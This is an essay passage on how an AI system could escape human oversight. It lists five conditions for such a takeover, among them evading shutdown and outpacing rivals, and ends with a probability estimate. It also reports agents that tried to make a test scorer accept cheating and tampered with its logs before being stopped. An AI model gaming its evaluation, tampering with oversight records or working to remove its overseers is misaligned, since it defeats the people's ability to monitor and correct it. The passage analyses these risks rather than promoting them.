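Every restraint in the table depends on an institution that continues to work. A cap does nothing if the gamer can change the records, and a court can't punish someone who controls the police. Richard III escaped punishment by becoming king. An AI system that could do something similar would make the human record of tax and banking almost irrelevant, since tax advisers have never been able to abolish the tax authority. For this to happen, several things would have to be true:

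1. **The system has a reason to do it.** It must expect to achieve more by removing its overseers than by working under them.
2. **It is far enough ahead in the skills that matter.** These might include hacking, persuasion and strategy. A large lead in tax law would not be enough.
3. **Nobody stops it in time.** The overseers must fail to notice the attempt, or be unable to switch the system off when they do.
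4. **No rival can resist it.** Other AI systems must be much weaker or take its side. Yudkowsky suggests that speed could turn a small head start into a decisive one. If the leading system works 50 times as fast as people, it can do about eight years of work in the two months before a competitor catches up.
5. **It can manage without people's cooperation.** Machines need electricity, repairs and spare parts. Yudkowsky thinks a strongly superhuman system might overcome this by inventing new technology, such as organisms of its own design.

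The agents that attacked Hugging Face met the first condition on a small scale. Greenblatt reports that they spent days trying to get the software that scored their test to accept cheating, and that they tried to tamper with its logs. Tampering with the overseer's logs was a way to get a better score, so they didn't need any ambition to rule the world to try it. But they fell far short of the other conditions, and OpenAI could still stop them once it knew what they were doing.

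Disagreements about the five premises compound quickly. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, will put the chance of all five at about 33%, while someone who gives each 50% will put it at about 3%.
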